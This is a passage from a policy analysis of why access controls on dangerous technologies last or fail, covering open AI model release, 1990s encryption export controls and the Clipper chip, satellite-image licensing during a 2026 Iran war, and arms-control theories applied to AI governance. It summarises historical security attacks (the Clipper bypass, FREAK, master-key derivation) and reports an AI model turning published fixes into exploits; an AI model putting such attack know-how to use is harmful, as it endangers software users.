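Critics stress that a developer cannot take back a published model. Özcan and colleagues note that developers struggle to enforce licences that forbid harmful uses. They also warn that well-meaning users can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards when they adapt it. They accept that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open models, but think it would be a mistake to wait for it.

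Özcan and colleagues propose releasing each model as openly as the evidence of its safety justifies. This would leave most models freely available and restrict only those with dangerous abilities. The rule is sensible for a single developer, but it controls access to those abilities only if every capable developer follows it. They acknowledge that one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. A cautious developer may therefore delay free release by only a few weeks.

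Still, a delay of a few weeks or months can be worthwhile for a model that is unusually good at hacking or biology, especially if no equivalent is available yet. The case for withholding a model is much weaker if people can already download one that is equally capable.

### What defenders can do in the time

AISI describes the gap as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. Whether that is long enough depends on how fast defenders work. Suppose a software company needs 20 days to find flaws with a restricted model and 30 days to fix them, and its customers take another 45 days to install the update, for a total of 95 days. If the lead time is 64 days, as with Kimi K3.1 Pro, some customers will still be vulnerable a month after attackers get an equivalent model. If the lead time is six months, all customers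 will have installed the update about three months before attackers get one.

AI has already made finding flaws much faster, but that is only the first step. Installing updates often takes longer because a hospital, for example, cannot restart its equipment whenever it likes, and some old devices no longer get updates at all.

Publishing a fix can help attackers by showing them the flaw. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes from six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each release. Software companies should therefore shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it. Organisations that use the software can install updates automatically and disconnect machines they cannot update.

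Biological defences take longer to build. The new US policy on DNA screening alone needs 11 months to take full effect. Current estimates of how long downloadable models take to catch up are all shorter than that, although they measure general and hacking ability, and the gap in biology may differ. Governments would be safer if they had screening and vaccine plans in place before a model with dangerous biological abilities appears, even if its developer keeps it behind an interface.

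## Encryption and satellite images: controls that gave way

In the 1990s the US government tried to keep foreigners from getting strong encryption, although anyone with a copy of the software could pass it on, as anyone with a downloaded AI model can today. It also licensed commercial imaging satellites and limited the detail in their images. Both controls gave way even though they had a licensing office, legal penalties and the support of powerful security agencies, so these features alone cannot explain why other controls lasted.

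### Forty bits for foreigners

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Its main users were once soldiers, spies and diplomats, and the State Department listed it as a munition, along with tanks and missiles. A company needed a licence to sell encryption software abroad, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, advised on whether to grant it. Americans could use any encryption they liked within the United States.

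In 1992 the government and the software industry agreed on faster approval for ordinary products. A company could usually get it if its software used one of two accepted encryption methods with a key of no more than 40 bits. Each bit is a 0 or a 1, so a 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. An eavesdropper can try them one after another until the message becomes readable.

In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, did this with about 250 ordinary workstations, which together tested some 100 billion keys an hour:

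1.1 trillion keys ÷ 100 billion keys an hour = 11 hours to try every key

On average, a search finds the right key halfway through, after five and a half hours. Goldberg found his in three and a half. Each extra bit doubles the work, so the same machines would have needed about 82 years to try every 56-bit key. But in 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, spent less than $250,000 on a machine that tested about 90 billion keys a second. It found a 56-bit key in 56 hours and could have tried every 40-bit key in 12 seconds.

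Netscape, which made the leading web browser, offered a 128-bit version to Americans and a 40-bit version to most foreigners. Some companies sold the same weak version everywhere because they didn't want to maintain two products, so the export rule left some Americans with weaker security too.

### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a compromise based on Clipper, a chip the NSA had designed to encrypt phone calls with an 80-bit key. Such a key has about a trillion times as many possible values as a 40-bit one. Each chip also had its own built-in key, and two government agencies would each keep half of a copy of that key. Police with legal authority for a wiretap could obtain both halves and listen. Anyone could buy a Clipper phone, and companies could export them.

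Supporters pointed out that criminals still talked on ordinary phones even though they knew about wiretaps, so many would probably use Clipper too. Critics replied that the scheme was voluntary, so careful criminals would buy something else. Foreign customers had little reason to want a phone if the US government held a copy of its key. The NSA also kept the encryption method secret, so outside experts couldn't check it.

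In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a way to block the government's access to calls encrypted with the Clipper chip. Each call began with a block of data that police needed to decrypt it. The receiving chip checked whether this block was genuine, but the check had only 16 bits, or 65,536 possible values. A user could try random blocks until one passed, usually in less than an hour, and then make an encrypted call that police could not decode. The government bought several thousand Clipper phones, but hardly anyone else wanted them.

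### How the encryption controls collapsed

Strong encryption was spreading abroad before the 40-bit agreement. In June 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years and dropped the case in January 1996. By then MIT Press had published the program's source code as a book, which the export rules did not restrict. Volunteers in Europe later scanned thousands of printed pages of a newer version's source code and turned them back into working software.

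Foreign companies also sold their own encryption products, since researchers had published the main methods in the 1970s. In 1999 a team at George Washington University counted 805 such products from 35 countries outside the United States and found that at least 167 used strong encryption. The count doesn't show how many people used them, and American companies still made most of the world's browsers and office software. The remaining bottleneck was therefore popular American products with built-in encryption.

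In 1995 Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, challenged the controls in court. The State Department had told him he needed an arms-export licence to publish an encryption program he had written. He argued that source code is speech, which the First Amendment protects. The government replied that it was regulating what the code did, not the ideas in it. In December 1996 a federal judge ruled that the licensing system unlawfully restrained speech in advance, and in May 1999 an appeals court agreed by two votes to one.

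Bernstein's victory was weaker than often claimed. It concerned source code, which programmers read and write, and did not directly free the finished products that companies sold. The appeals court also agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel and withdrew its decision. The government changed its rules before the rehearing, so the ruling never became a binding precedent.

Commercial pressure was harder to put off. A 1998 study by the Economic Strategy Institute estimated that the controls would cost the American economy between $35 billion and $96 billion over five years, though industry had good reason to favour high estimates. The National Research Council, which advises the government, had more cautiously estimated in its 1996 report on encryption that lost sales came to at least a few hundred million dollars a year.

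The Council's report mattered because 13 of the 16 members of its committee had received classified briefings, so officials could not easily say that the committee did not understand the threat. The committee accepted that the controls had slowed the spread of strong encryption abroad, but concluded that wider use would do more good than harm. It recommended relaxing the controls without abolishing them, and advised the government not to promote schemes like Clipper aggressively before anyone had tested them properly.

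Later that year President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's controls. Companies could export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop a way for police to recover the keys. Officials dropped that condition in 1998. By 1999 a bill to end most of the controls had 258 sponsors in the House of Representatives, more than half its members. In January 2000 the administration let companies export products with keys of any length to most customers after a single technical review. People who published source code online only had to notify the government.

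The bottleneck disappeared first, in 1991. Court rulings added pressure from 1996, but the controls ended only when the government had lost its majority in Congress on the issue. Some rules remain. Encryption still has its own entry among the current export exceptions, which BIS's *License Exceptions* defines as permissions to export, under stated conditions, goods that would otherwise need a licence.

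### What the controls gained and cost

The NSA's best argument was that the controls did not have to stop every foreigner. Most people use whatever encryption comes with their software, so keeping it weak in popular products let the agency read much foreign traffic for several more years. FBI director Louis Freeh worried more about criminals. He cited Ramzi Yousef, a terrorist whose laptop held encrypted files about a plot to blow up American airliners.

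The controls were a poor defence against someone like Yousef, who had a strong reason to find a better program. They worked best against people who never thought about encryption. The value of the intelligence is mostly secret, so outsiders can't say whether the delay was worthwhile. The police figures are public and were reassuring at first. American courts reported that investigators encountered encryption in 22 wiretaps that ended in 2000, but that it never prevented them from understanding the conversations.

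The export rules continued to weaken security long after they were relaxed. In March 2015 researchers disclosed the FREAK attack, which used the weak "export-grade" option that many programs still contained. Someone who intercepted a connection could trick the browser and the website into using a 512-bit RSA key. RSA keys have to be much longer than the keys described above, and 512 bits had been their export limit. Cracking one cost about $100 in rented computing. More than a third of the secure websites that researchers scanned, including the NSA's public site, still accepted these keys 15 years after most companies had stopped needing them.

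### Licensing cameras in orbit

American licensing covered only some of the sellers of satellite images, which had looked easier to control than encryption because satellites can't be copied like software. Under a law Congress passed in 1992, every American company that operates an imaging satellite needs a licence from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), part of the Commerce Department. But France had been selling satellite pictures since 1986, and Russia began selling much sharper ones in 1992.

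President Clinton's 1994 directive, a precedent KeepTrack (2026) describes, let American companies compete in the satellite image market. The government would license detailed imaging, but for national security or foreign policy reasons it could order a company to stop taking or selling pictures of an area, a power known as shutter control. A security argument for letting the companies grow was that Washington would have some influence over which pictures foreign customers could get if they bought them from American firms.

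Licences also limited resolution, the width of the ground each pixel covers. A car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide covers about two pixels at a resolution of 2 metres, 32 at 50 centimetres and 130 at 25 centimetres. It is a smudge at 2 metres, but at 25 centimetres an analyst can often tell it from a small truck. For years American companies had to blur pictures sharper than 50 centimetres before selling them to ordinary customers. The government lowered the limit to 25 centimetres in 2014.

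A stricter limit applied to images of Israel. In 1996 Congress barred American companies from selling images of the country that were more detailed than those available from foreign companies, and officials set the limit at a resolution of 2 metres. From about 2012 the French company now called Airbus sold half-metre images of Israel. Although the law required officials to follow the foreign market, they took about eight years to respond, changing the limit to 40 centimetres in 2020. Archaeologists had complained that the old limit made it harder to monitor damage to ancient sites.

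### A rule that loosens itself

NOAA's *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020) applied the same idea to the whole industry. An earlier draft had sorted satellites into low and high risk, and companies complained that nearly all of them would count as high risk, according to SpaceNews. The final rule instead asks who else can supply "substantially the same" data:

| Tier | Who else can supply the data | Main controls |
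|---|---|---|
| 1 | A source that needs no US licence, usually a foreign company | Few conditions |
| 2 | Only other American licence holders | Temporary limits on collecting or releasing images; rules on photographing other satellites |
| 3 | Nobody | The same as Tier 2, plus temporary conditions written for that system |

Suppose an American company launches the first satellite that can photograph objects 10 centimetres across. It starts in Tier 3. Two years later another American company matches it, and both belong in Tier 2. When a Chinese company begins to sell similar pictures, both American companies move to Tier 1, and the government can no longer use the rule to order them to withhold images in a crisis. The Tier 3 conditions apply only until officials notify the company that it belongs in a lower tier, according to eCFR's *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020),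 the online text of the regulation.

The foreign supply of satellite images keeps growing. In November 2026 the Finnish company Iceye announced a radar satellite that can take images at a resolution as fine as 11 centimetres (Jewett, 2026, *Iceye’s Fifth Generation SAR Satellite Built for 11cm Resolution*). Radar works at night and through cloud.

The Commerce Department presented the 2020 rule as a way to keep American companies in the lead, and said it would end most operating restrictions, including limits on resolution. The Space Review explains that officials had little to gain from restricting an American system if a foreign one offered the same images. Commerce uses the same reasoning in its foreign-availability test for other exports, but for satellites officials apply it when they issue the licence.

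The rule has a weakness from a military point of view. Two similar satellites pass over a target at different times, so an enemy who can buy images from both sees it more often than one who can buy only from the foreign company. A foreign seller may also refuse a customer during a war, so images that are available elsewhere in peacetime may not be available then.

As with encryption, the bottleneck disappeared first. Foreign companies were selling satellite images before the American licensing system had properly begun, and their growing range weakened the case for strict limits. Political support for those limits then fell as American companies lost business. Courts played almost no part. The Columbia Journalism Review's *Blind Spots* (2026) notes that the government has never formally used shutter control, so nobody has had an order to challenge.

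### The 2026 Iran war

The government also limited access to images by buying them, without ordering any company to withhold them. In October 2001, at the start of the war in Afghanistan, the Pentagon began paying about $2 million a month for all the available pictures from the only commercial satellite that could photograph the country in fine detail.

Planet Labs, a Californian company with more than 200 satellites, photographs most of the world's land every day. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, the company began on 6 March to delay its new images of the Gulf by four days. Within a week it had extended the delay to 14 days and added Iran. On 4 April it announced that it would indefinitely withhold images of the region taken since 9 March, because the US government had asked all providers to do so. *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold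 Iran war images* (Shakil, 2026) reports that Planet would still release some images for urgent needs or in the public interest. Customers who had received images by subscription now had to ask for permission case by case.

Planet described the government's request as voluntary, but it had a commercial reason to agree. The US government is the largest customer of both Planet and its rival Vantor, according to Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026). A contract can therefore give officials influence that a licence no longer gives them. Vantor also restricted images, but said it was following its own long-standing policy and that the government had not contacted it.

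Planet said it wanted to stop enemies from using its pictures to attack American and allied forces and civilians. The danger was plausible, since Iran was firing missiles and drones at bases in the Gulf. CJR found no evidence that Iran had used pictures from an American company, though news organisations reported that Iran had received targeting data from Russia and images from China. Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, thought a two-week delay would solve the targeting problem and guessed that the indefinite delay had more to do with embarrassment.

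The two-week delay is easy to defend, because a picture of parked aircraft is soon out of date, while a picture of a bombed building remains useful as evidence. There is some case for a longer delay, because radar stations and fuel tanks don't move, and an attacker can use later pictures to see whether it needs to strike them again. But that argument doesn't explain why the restrictions also covered Gaza and southern Lebanon. If officials did want to hide embarrassing damage, they were using a safety measure for another purpose, which Hacker and colleagues call conversion.

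Early in the war, journalists had used satellite images to investigate a strike on a school in the Iranian town of Minab that killed about 175 people, most of them children. President Trump denied that the United States was responsible. According to GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026), news organisations reported that a US military investigation later concluded that it was. Benjamin Strick, an investigator who works with public sources, told CJR that independent checks matter most in the first one to three days after a strike. Abdel-Ghani's *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (2026) says the restrictions also made it harder to monitor Iran's nuclear programme at a time when international inspectors had little access.

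The substitutes were good enough to weaken the restrictions from the start. Breaking Defense's *Nowhere to hide* (2026) reports that Airbus was still supplying pictures of battle damage to American news organisations. China had more than 640 commercial imaging satellites, according to To Vima, and a dealer in Dubai advertised images "with no export license delays". Iran published its own pictures of damaged American bases. The *Washington Post* checked these pictures against older Planet images and free European ones, and found damage to 217 structures and 11 pieces of equipment at 15 sites, far more than officials had acknowledged.

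In May the government tried to extend control to the foreign suppliers by imposing sanctions on three Chinese firms for providing images to Iran. One of them, MizarVision, used the sanctions notice in a recruitment advertisement, according to IBTimes UK's *Chinese Firms Used AI Satellites to Show Iran Exactly Where US Troops*. General Chance Saltzman, head of the US Space Force, had already said that the military would have to adapt to being visible and should include enemy use of commercial images in its war games.

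The restrictions then loosened. By early July Planet had released images that gave one of the clearest views yet of the damage to Iranian military sites, according to Israel National News' *Satellite photos show scope of damage to Iran* (2026). In October the image dealer Apollo Mapping told customers in *Update On Global Security Zones & Data Delivery Options* that the areas it could not supply had shrunk significantly, but in November Planet's access had still only partly returned. The House Intelligence Committee has asked for a new plan to regulate satellite companies that work with the government. The plan could give officials more power over Planet and Vantor, but none over Chinese companies. Those companies quickly offered pictures of the same places, according to Kevin O'Connell, a former head of the US Office of Space Commerce.

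## Explanations of why access controls last, tested on the cases

Most research on why access controls last or fail comes from arms control, and much of it concerns nuclear weapons. Hardly anyone has tested the same ideas on drug schedules or laboratory registers. A simple model of one user's choice makes the theories easier to compare, because each mainly explains a different part of that choice.

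### A user's choice between two routes

Suppose a laboratory can get a technology with a licence or by some other route. In this illustrative model, it stays inside the licensed route when

v − c ≥ u − a − pL

where v is the value of licensed access, c the cost of compliance, u the value of the outside route, a the cost of obtaining it, p the chance of getting caught and L the penalty.

With invented numbers, say licensed access is worth 100 to the laboratory and compliance costs 30. The outside route is worth 90 and costs 40 to obtain. It also carries a 5 percent chance of a penalty of 200, an expected loss of 10. The laboratory stays, but a cheap substitute or heavy paperwork would drive it out:

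| Situation | Licensed route | Outside route | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 − 30 = 70 | 90 − 40 − 10 = 40 | Stays |
| Cheap substitute (a falls to 5) | 100 − 30 = 70 | 90 − 5 − 10 = 75 | Leaves |
| Heavy paperwork (c rises to 65) | 100 − 65 = 35 | 90 − 40 − 10 = 40 | Leaves |
| Cheap substitute, and p doubles to 10 percent | 100 − 30 = 70 | 90 − 5 − 20 = 65 | Stays |

Better enforcement can win the laboratory back only if the substitute is illegal. Nobody can fine a newspaper for buying a French satellite picture.

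Users differ, so a change in the rules usually affects the behavior of only some of them. Suppose 100 laboratories have outside costs spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the other numbers are the same as at the start. Laboratories with an outside cost of at least 10 stay, so coverage is about 90 percent. If the cost of compliance doubles to 60, only those with an outside cost of at least 40 stay, and coverage falls to about 60 percent, even though the substitute has not improved.

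The model leaves out the possibility that a law-abiding laboratory might stop the work because compliance is too expensive. Some select-agent laboratories did this, and it is a form of drift toward monopoly. The left side of the formula also doesn't matter for a criminal who could never get a licence. He takes the outside route whenever u is greater than a + pL, so cutting paperwork keeps honest users in the system but doesn't stop him.

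### Telling military use from civilian use

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) sorts technologies by two properties that affect how well governments can police an agreement. The first is distinguishability, which is how easily an observer can tell military use from civilian use. Cheating is hard to catch when it looks like civilian use. Distinguishability depends on what the equipment looks like, whether both uses share a development path, where owners deploy it and how quickly they can convert it. The second property is integration, which is how widely a country's armed forces and economy use the technology. High integration makes inspection risky because inspectors may learn about much more than the item they came to check.

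When a technology is deeply integrated and its military and civilian uses are hard to distinguish, it falls into what Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone", where an agreement needs intrusive inspection but governments cannot safely allow it. They examined 24 weapons technologies, which they counted as 29 episodes because some changed category over time. Five episodes were in the dead zone, including cyber weapons and biological weapons since 1953. Of the five, only biological weapons produced an agreement, and that agreement has no verification system.

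By their own assessment, 23 of the 29 episodes strongly support the theory, one supports it moderately, five are neutral and none count against it. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because few outcomes could have contradicted the theory. For a technology that is hard to distinguish but has few uses, both a treaty with intrusive inspections and a failure to agree on inspections count as support.

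Technologies that changed category are better evidence. In the early 1960s, Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites, and talks on freezing missile numbers failed when Moscow rejected inspections. By the early 1970s, the missiles were in underground silos and looked quite different from space rockets, and the superpowers agreed on limits without inspections. Satellites became harder to distinguish from weapons. A spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989.

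Among access controls, nuclear safeguards fit the theory best. An enrichment plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material, so inspectors have to go inside, but they learn little there about the country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets from West Germany's nuclear industry. They mentioned no wider military risk, and they saw an advantage in showing Moscow that they were not building a bomb.

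Drug scheduling fits Vaynman and Volpe's theory worst. An oxycodone tablet looks the same whether a patient or a dealer holds it, and doctors use opioids throughout medicine. If the theory applied here, control should have been hopeless, yet drug licensing has lasted more than a century. The theory probably fits badly because Vaynman and Volpe were explaining agreements between rival governments, whereas a government that inspects its own pharmacies reveals nothing to an enemy.

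The same distinction matters for AI. Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall into the dead zone and suggest that governments regulate how others use it instead of whether they have it, although governments could then respond only after the damage was done. Their forecast is about treaties, and it does not imply that a company will fail to control a model on its own servers, where it can already see every request.

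Vaynman and Volpe deliberately left out cryptology and other supporting technologies. Governments had little to gain from mutual restraint in these technologies, so counting the absence of agreements would have made the theory look stronger than it was. For the same reason, the lack of agreements on encryption is not further support for the theory, even though encryption is used everywhere and its military uses are hard to distinguish from its civilian ones.

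### When inspectors learn too much

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, focus on the danger of inspection itself. In their model, one state could secretly arm and another monitors it. Inspections must be likely enough to catch cheating that they deter it, but they must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather use the information to attack. If no level of inspection meets both conditions, the two sides cannot make a deal.

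Leaving out the discount the model applies to future gains, the first condition is roughly:

chance that cheating comes to light × largest possible reward for complying ≥ chance that arming succeeds × gain from the new weapons − cost of arming

Suppose an attempt to arm has a 10 percent chance of success in each period, the weapons would bring a gain of 200, and the attempt itself brings a loss of 2. The expected gain from cheating is 0.1 × 200 − 2 = 18. If the reward for complying is worth 50, the chance of discovery must be at least 36 percent to deter cheating. In the model, a successful attempt always becomes known, which accounts for 10 of the 36 percentage points. Inspectors therefore have to detect about 29 percent of the unsuccessful attempts. If they could do that only by visiting places that would make good bombing targets, the deal would fail.

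Iraq in the 1990s is Coe and Vaynman's main example. The office that hid Iraq's weapons work also guarded Saddam Hussein, and American intelligence had infiltrated inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. Iraq kept obstructing visits to that office and to his palaces even after it had suspended its weapons programmes, and American officials took this as a sign of guilt.

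Iran since June 2025 is the closest match among the cases. Inspectors need to find its enriched uranium, and anyone planning another air strike would need to find it too. Coe and Vaynman had already noted that the 2015 deal allowed close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of military bases.

Careful design can make inspection less dangerous. When the superpowers negotiated the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it could not accept them itself. A later proposal confined the closest monitoring to one missile factory, where a sensor would recognise banned missiles without revealing the technical details of others. AI companies have a milder version of this problem, because the monitoring that catches hackers also exposes honest customers' business.

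This theory does not fit well with cases where the authorities had the information and did not act on it. Inspectors found discrepancies in North Korea's plutonium accounts in 1992, and the DEA had records of the pills going to small-town pharmacies. In the user's formula, the main problem was L, which was too small or came too late, rather than p. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, complains that the US government tends to overlook violations to protect the negotiating process, and warns that this may prolong an agreement while betraying its purpose. A control can therefore remain formally in place partly because nobody enforces it.

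### Suppliers that hold together

The cost of the outside route, a, depends on who is willing to sell. *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (Gheorghe 2019) divides the nuclear market into buyers, suppliers and "thwarters", the great powers that try to stop dangerous sales. When suppliers compete, a buyer can play them off against one another to get weaker conditions. The great powers can prevent this by organising the suppliers into a cartel, but only if their rivalry is mild enough for them to cooperate.

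Gheorghe counts seven states that acquired nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1974, two from 1975 to 1990, and one from 1991 to 2014. South Africa also gave up its weapons in the last period. The timing fits the theory, since suppliers began to organise in the 1970s. But the first three of the seven had tested bombs by 1952, before there was much of an export market. The slowdown is less striking without them, from one new nuclear state every five and a half years on average between 1953 and 1974 to one every eight years between 1975 and 1990.

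In an earlier article, Coe and Vaynman (2015) also credited collusion between the superpowers. They argued that Washington and Moscow had to coerce some states, and could do so only because most others complied willingly. Contrary to previous studies, they concluded that the arrangement had substantially reduced proliferation.

Established sellers may support a cartel because it protects them from new competitors. Four firms dominated uranium enrichment in 2009. *Market Power in Uranium Enrichment* (2009) explains that they benefited when governments discouraged other countries from entering the business. The paper adds that such an industry would normally be regulated or publicly owned.

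 American satellite companies had the opposite incentive. Licensing cost them sales to foreign competitors, so they lobbied to loosen it.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group is the best case for the cartel explanation. Ephedrine is the hardest to reconcile with it, because the drug leaked even though it came from only nine factories. A small number of suppliers helps only if the authorities can also restrict what happens after the sale.

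The theory leads Gheorghe to expect more proliferation as the world moves away from American dominance, a shift dated to around 2014. Petrovics (2026), in *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, similarly warns that competition between the United States, China and Russia is eroding the cooperation that nuclear control was built on. No new country has acquired nuclear weapons since 2014. But by Gheorghe's count only one did so in the 24 years before that, so twelve years without another is weak evidence against the prediction.

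### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

Publishing a method makes it easier for everyone to obtain, including people who want to misuse it. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask when defenders gain enough from publication to make up for this. Attackers gain little if they would have found the method anyway or can't understand it. They gain most in a "Goldilocks zone", where they are skilled enough to use a discovery but not to make it themselves.

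Defenders gain if a good remedy exists and is easy to distribute. Programmers can often fix a software flaw within weeks and send the fix to users automatically. Locks are harder to fix. In 2003 Matt Blaze, who had earlier found the flaw in the Clipper chip, published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary one. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which meant changing locks by hand. There is hardly any remedy for nuclear weapons, and knowing how a centrifuge is designed does not help anyone protect themselves from a bomb.

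Scientists often defend publishing a risky paper by arguing that someone else will soon publish the same result. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this argument and suggest that scientists ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. That is a good rule for a field that can coordinate, but a laboratory that withholds a result while its competitors ignore the rule loses the credit and delays publication only briefly.

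Encryption supports the theory. It mainly protects its users, so banks, companies and ordinary computer users had a reason to oppose the export limits, whereas centrifuge designs have no comparable group of users. The theory has more difficulty explaining pathogen research, where scientists still publish most sequences even though vaccines can take years to develop and none exists for HIV. The theory is therefore a better guide to which controls are worth keeping than to which ones will last.

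In 2020 Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases. Many misuses exploit human habits, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone, which a software update can't fix. Shevlane and Dafoe considered software flaws much safer to disclose. That judgement depended on users receiving fixes before attackers could exploit the flaws, but AI models can now turn some published fixes into working attacks before users receive them. This strengthens the case for giving defenders early, restricted access.

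### Perhaps few people wanted to misuse the technology

A rival explanation is that hardly anyone wants a nuclear weapon or a vial of plague, so u is low and almost any rule will appear to work. Gheorghe acknowledges that many states acquire nuclear technology for peaceful purposes and never show interest in a bomb. Similarly, OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse while it was releasing GPT-2 in stages, which may mean only that few people saw a use for the model.

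Drug controls give this explanation some support, because demand for misuse was plainly heavy and the controls leaked badly. The select-agent rules have leaked much less, but very few people have tried to get round them.

Low demand cannot fully explain why controls on nuclear weapons have lasted. More than thirty states have sought the bomb and only ten have acquired it, according to the publisher's description of Gheorghe's *Market of Doom*. Some of these states did little more than explore the idea, but others went further. Bell et al. (2023) cite research showing that the United States pressed or persuaded West Germany, South Korea, Sweden and Taiwan to abandon their programmes. Libya ordered centrifuges from Khan's network, but a shipment was intercepted at sea.

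Demand also depends partly on the control. A government may never start a weapons programme because it expects sanctions, and then appear uninterested. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, adopt the view that proliferation needs both willingness and opportunity. They suggest that countries once put off by the difficulty of building a bomb might reconsider if AI made it easier. If so, demand was low in past decades partly because bombs were hard to build, and it could rise.

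### What comparative studies recommend for AI

To find lessons for AI, *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares five security arrangements: the IAEA, the START treaties on American and Russian nuclear arsenals, the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which governments coordinate export controls. It describes each one's purpose and powers, how its members make decisions and what happened when somebody broke the rules.

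They concluded that an AI agreement would need strong verification and a way to keep up with technical change. The agreement should also balance openness against secrecy, give leading AI countries a suitable role without ignoring the rest, and share benefits so that countries want to join. Sharing benefits would raise v, as the nuclear bargain does by offering reactors and fuel.

The Biological Weapons Convention is the best evidence for the value of verification. It has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme until defectors exposed it. But verification did not make agreements last longer in this sample. The Convention is still in force, while New START's on-site inspections stopped during the war in Ukraine and the treaty has now expired. Inspections make an agreement more useful, but an unhappy member can refuse them. Wassenaar has a different problem, because its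 members must agree by consensus to update its control list, and critics accuse Russia of blocking changes.

An obvious objection to all such comparisons is that software, unlike uranium, can be copied freely. A country that gives away 25 kg of enriched uranium no longer has it, but someone who shares a model file keeps it, and everyone who downloads it has it too. Once the file has spread this way, a falls close to zero for anyone with suitable computers, and no inspector can count the copies.

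Keeping a model behind an interface can control access as long as nobody publishes an equivalent. Another option is to control computer chips, which are physical and come from few factories. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a worldwide "pause button" for training very large models in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*. They would register and track advanced chips, license their buyers and build limits into the hardware. They draw on nuclear, chemical and export controls, and they openly want governments to be able to halt AI development.

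Chips make a better bottleneck than files, but a fixed limit on computing becomes less effective as training methods improve. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention a possible ceiling of 10^25 calculations. If better methods halved the computing needed each year, a model that takes 10^25 calculations to train today would take an eighth as many in three years, well below the ceiling. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that experts lower the limit regularly. Even then, chip controls would restrict the training of new models but do much less to restrict running copies of existing ones, which takes far less hardware.

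AI may also weaken older controls. Allison and Herzog compare the technologies that help a country hide a weapons programme with those that help others detect it. They start with scores of 20 for concealment and 50 for detection, which gives detection a 30-point lead. If concealment gained 10 points a year and detection stood still, that lead would disappear in three years. The numbers are arbitrary, but it is plausible that concealment would gain on detection, because commercial AI improves steadily whether or not any country is seeking a bomb, while inspectors have usually gained new powers and tools only after a crisis, such as the discovery of Iraq's programme in 1991.

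Others doubt that governments could use AI so easily. Allison and Herzog cite Alexander Montgomery, who suggests that states may struggle to fit new technologies into nuclear programmes, as they often did in the past. Allison and Herzog reply that AI differs from specialised machinery because many people in most countries already know how to use it. Neither side can point to a case of AI-assisted proliferation, and enriching uranium still takes a large plant.

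### What so few cases can show

A single clear counterexample disproves a sweeping claim, so four existing controls and two that gave way are enough to test one. For example, encryption controls gave way even though they carried legal penalties, so such penalties don't guarantee that a control will last.

Six cases cannot show how much any one condition contributed. A feature that occurs in four of the six cases by chance has a one in 15 chance of being present in all four surviving controls and absent from both failures. A researcher who tried 15 independent features of this kind would have about a 64 percent chance of finding at least one perfect match, and could easily mistake it for the cause.

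The cases are not independent, either. The US government created or led most of these controls, mainly while it was the strongest power in the world, so they may have survived partly because of American power, and comparing them with each other cannot show whether they did. People also tend to describe a control's bottleneck as strong if they know the control survived and as weak if they know it failed.

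The same event can support several theories. Coe and Vaynman attribute the missile agreements of the 1970s to better spy satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe credit the growing difference between missiles and space rockets. Vaynman has since proposed that domestic political upheaval, such as a change of leader, can make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026). The 1987 missile treaty could fit that account as well as the one about safer inspections, because Mikhail Gorbachev had become Soviet leader two years earlier.

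Comparing a single case before and after a change is more convincing than comparing different cases, because much else stays the same. Studies of reformulated OxyContin and the 1995 methamphetamine shortage took this approach. They can measure the effect of one change over a few years, but they cannot show whether the whole arrangement would have lasted thirty years without that change.
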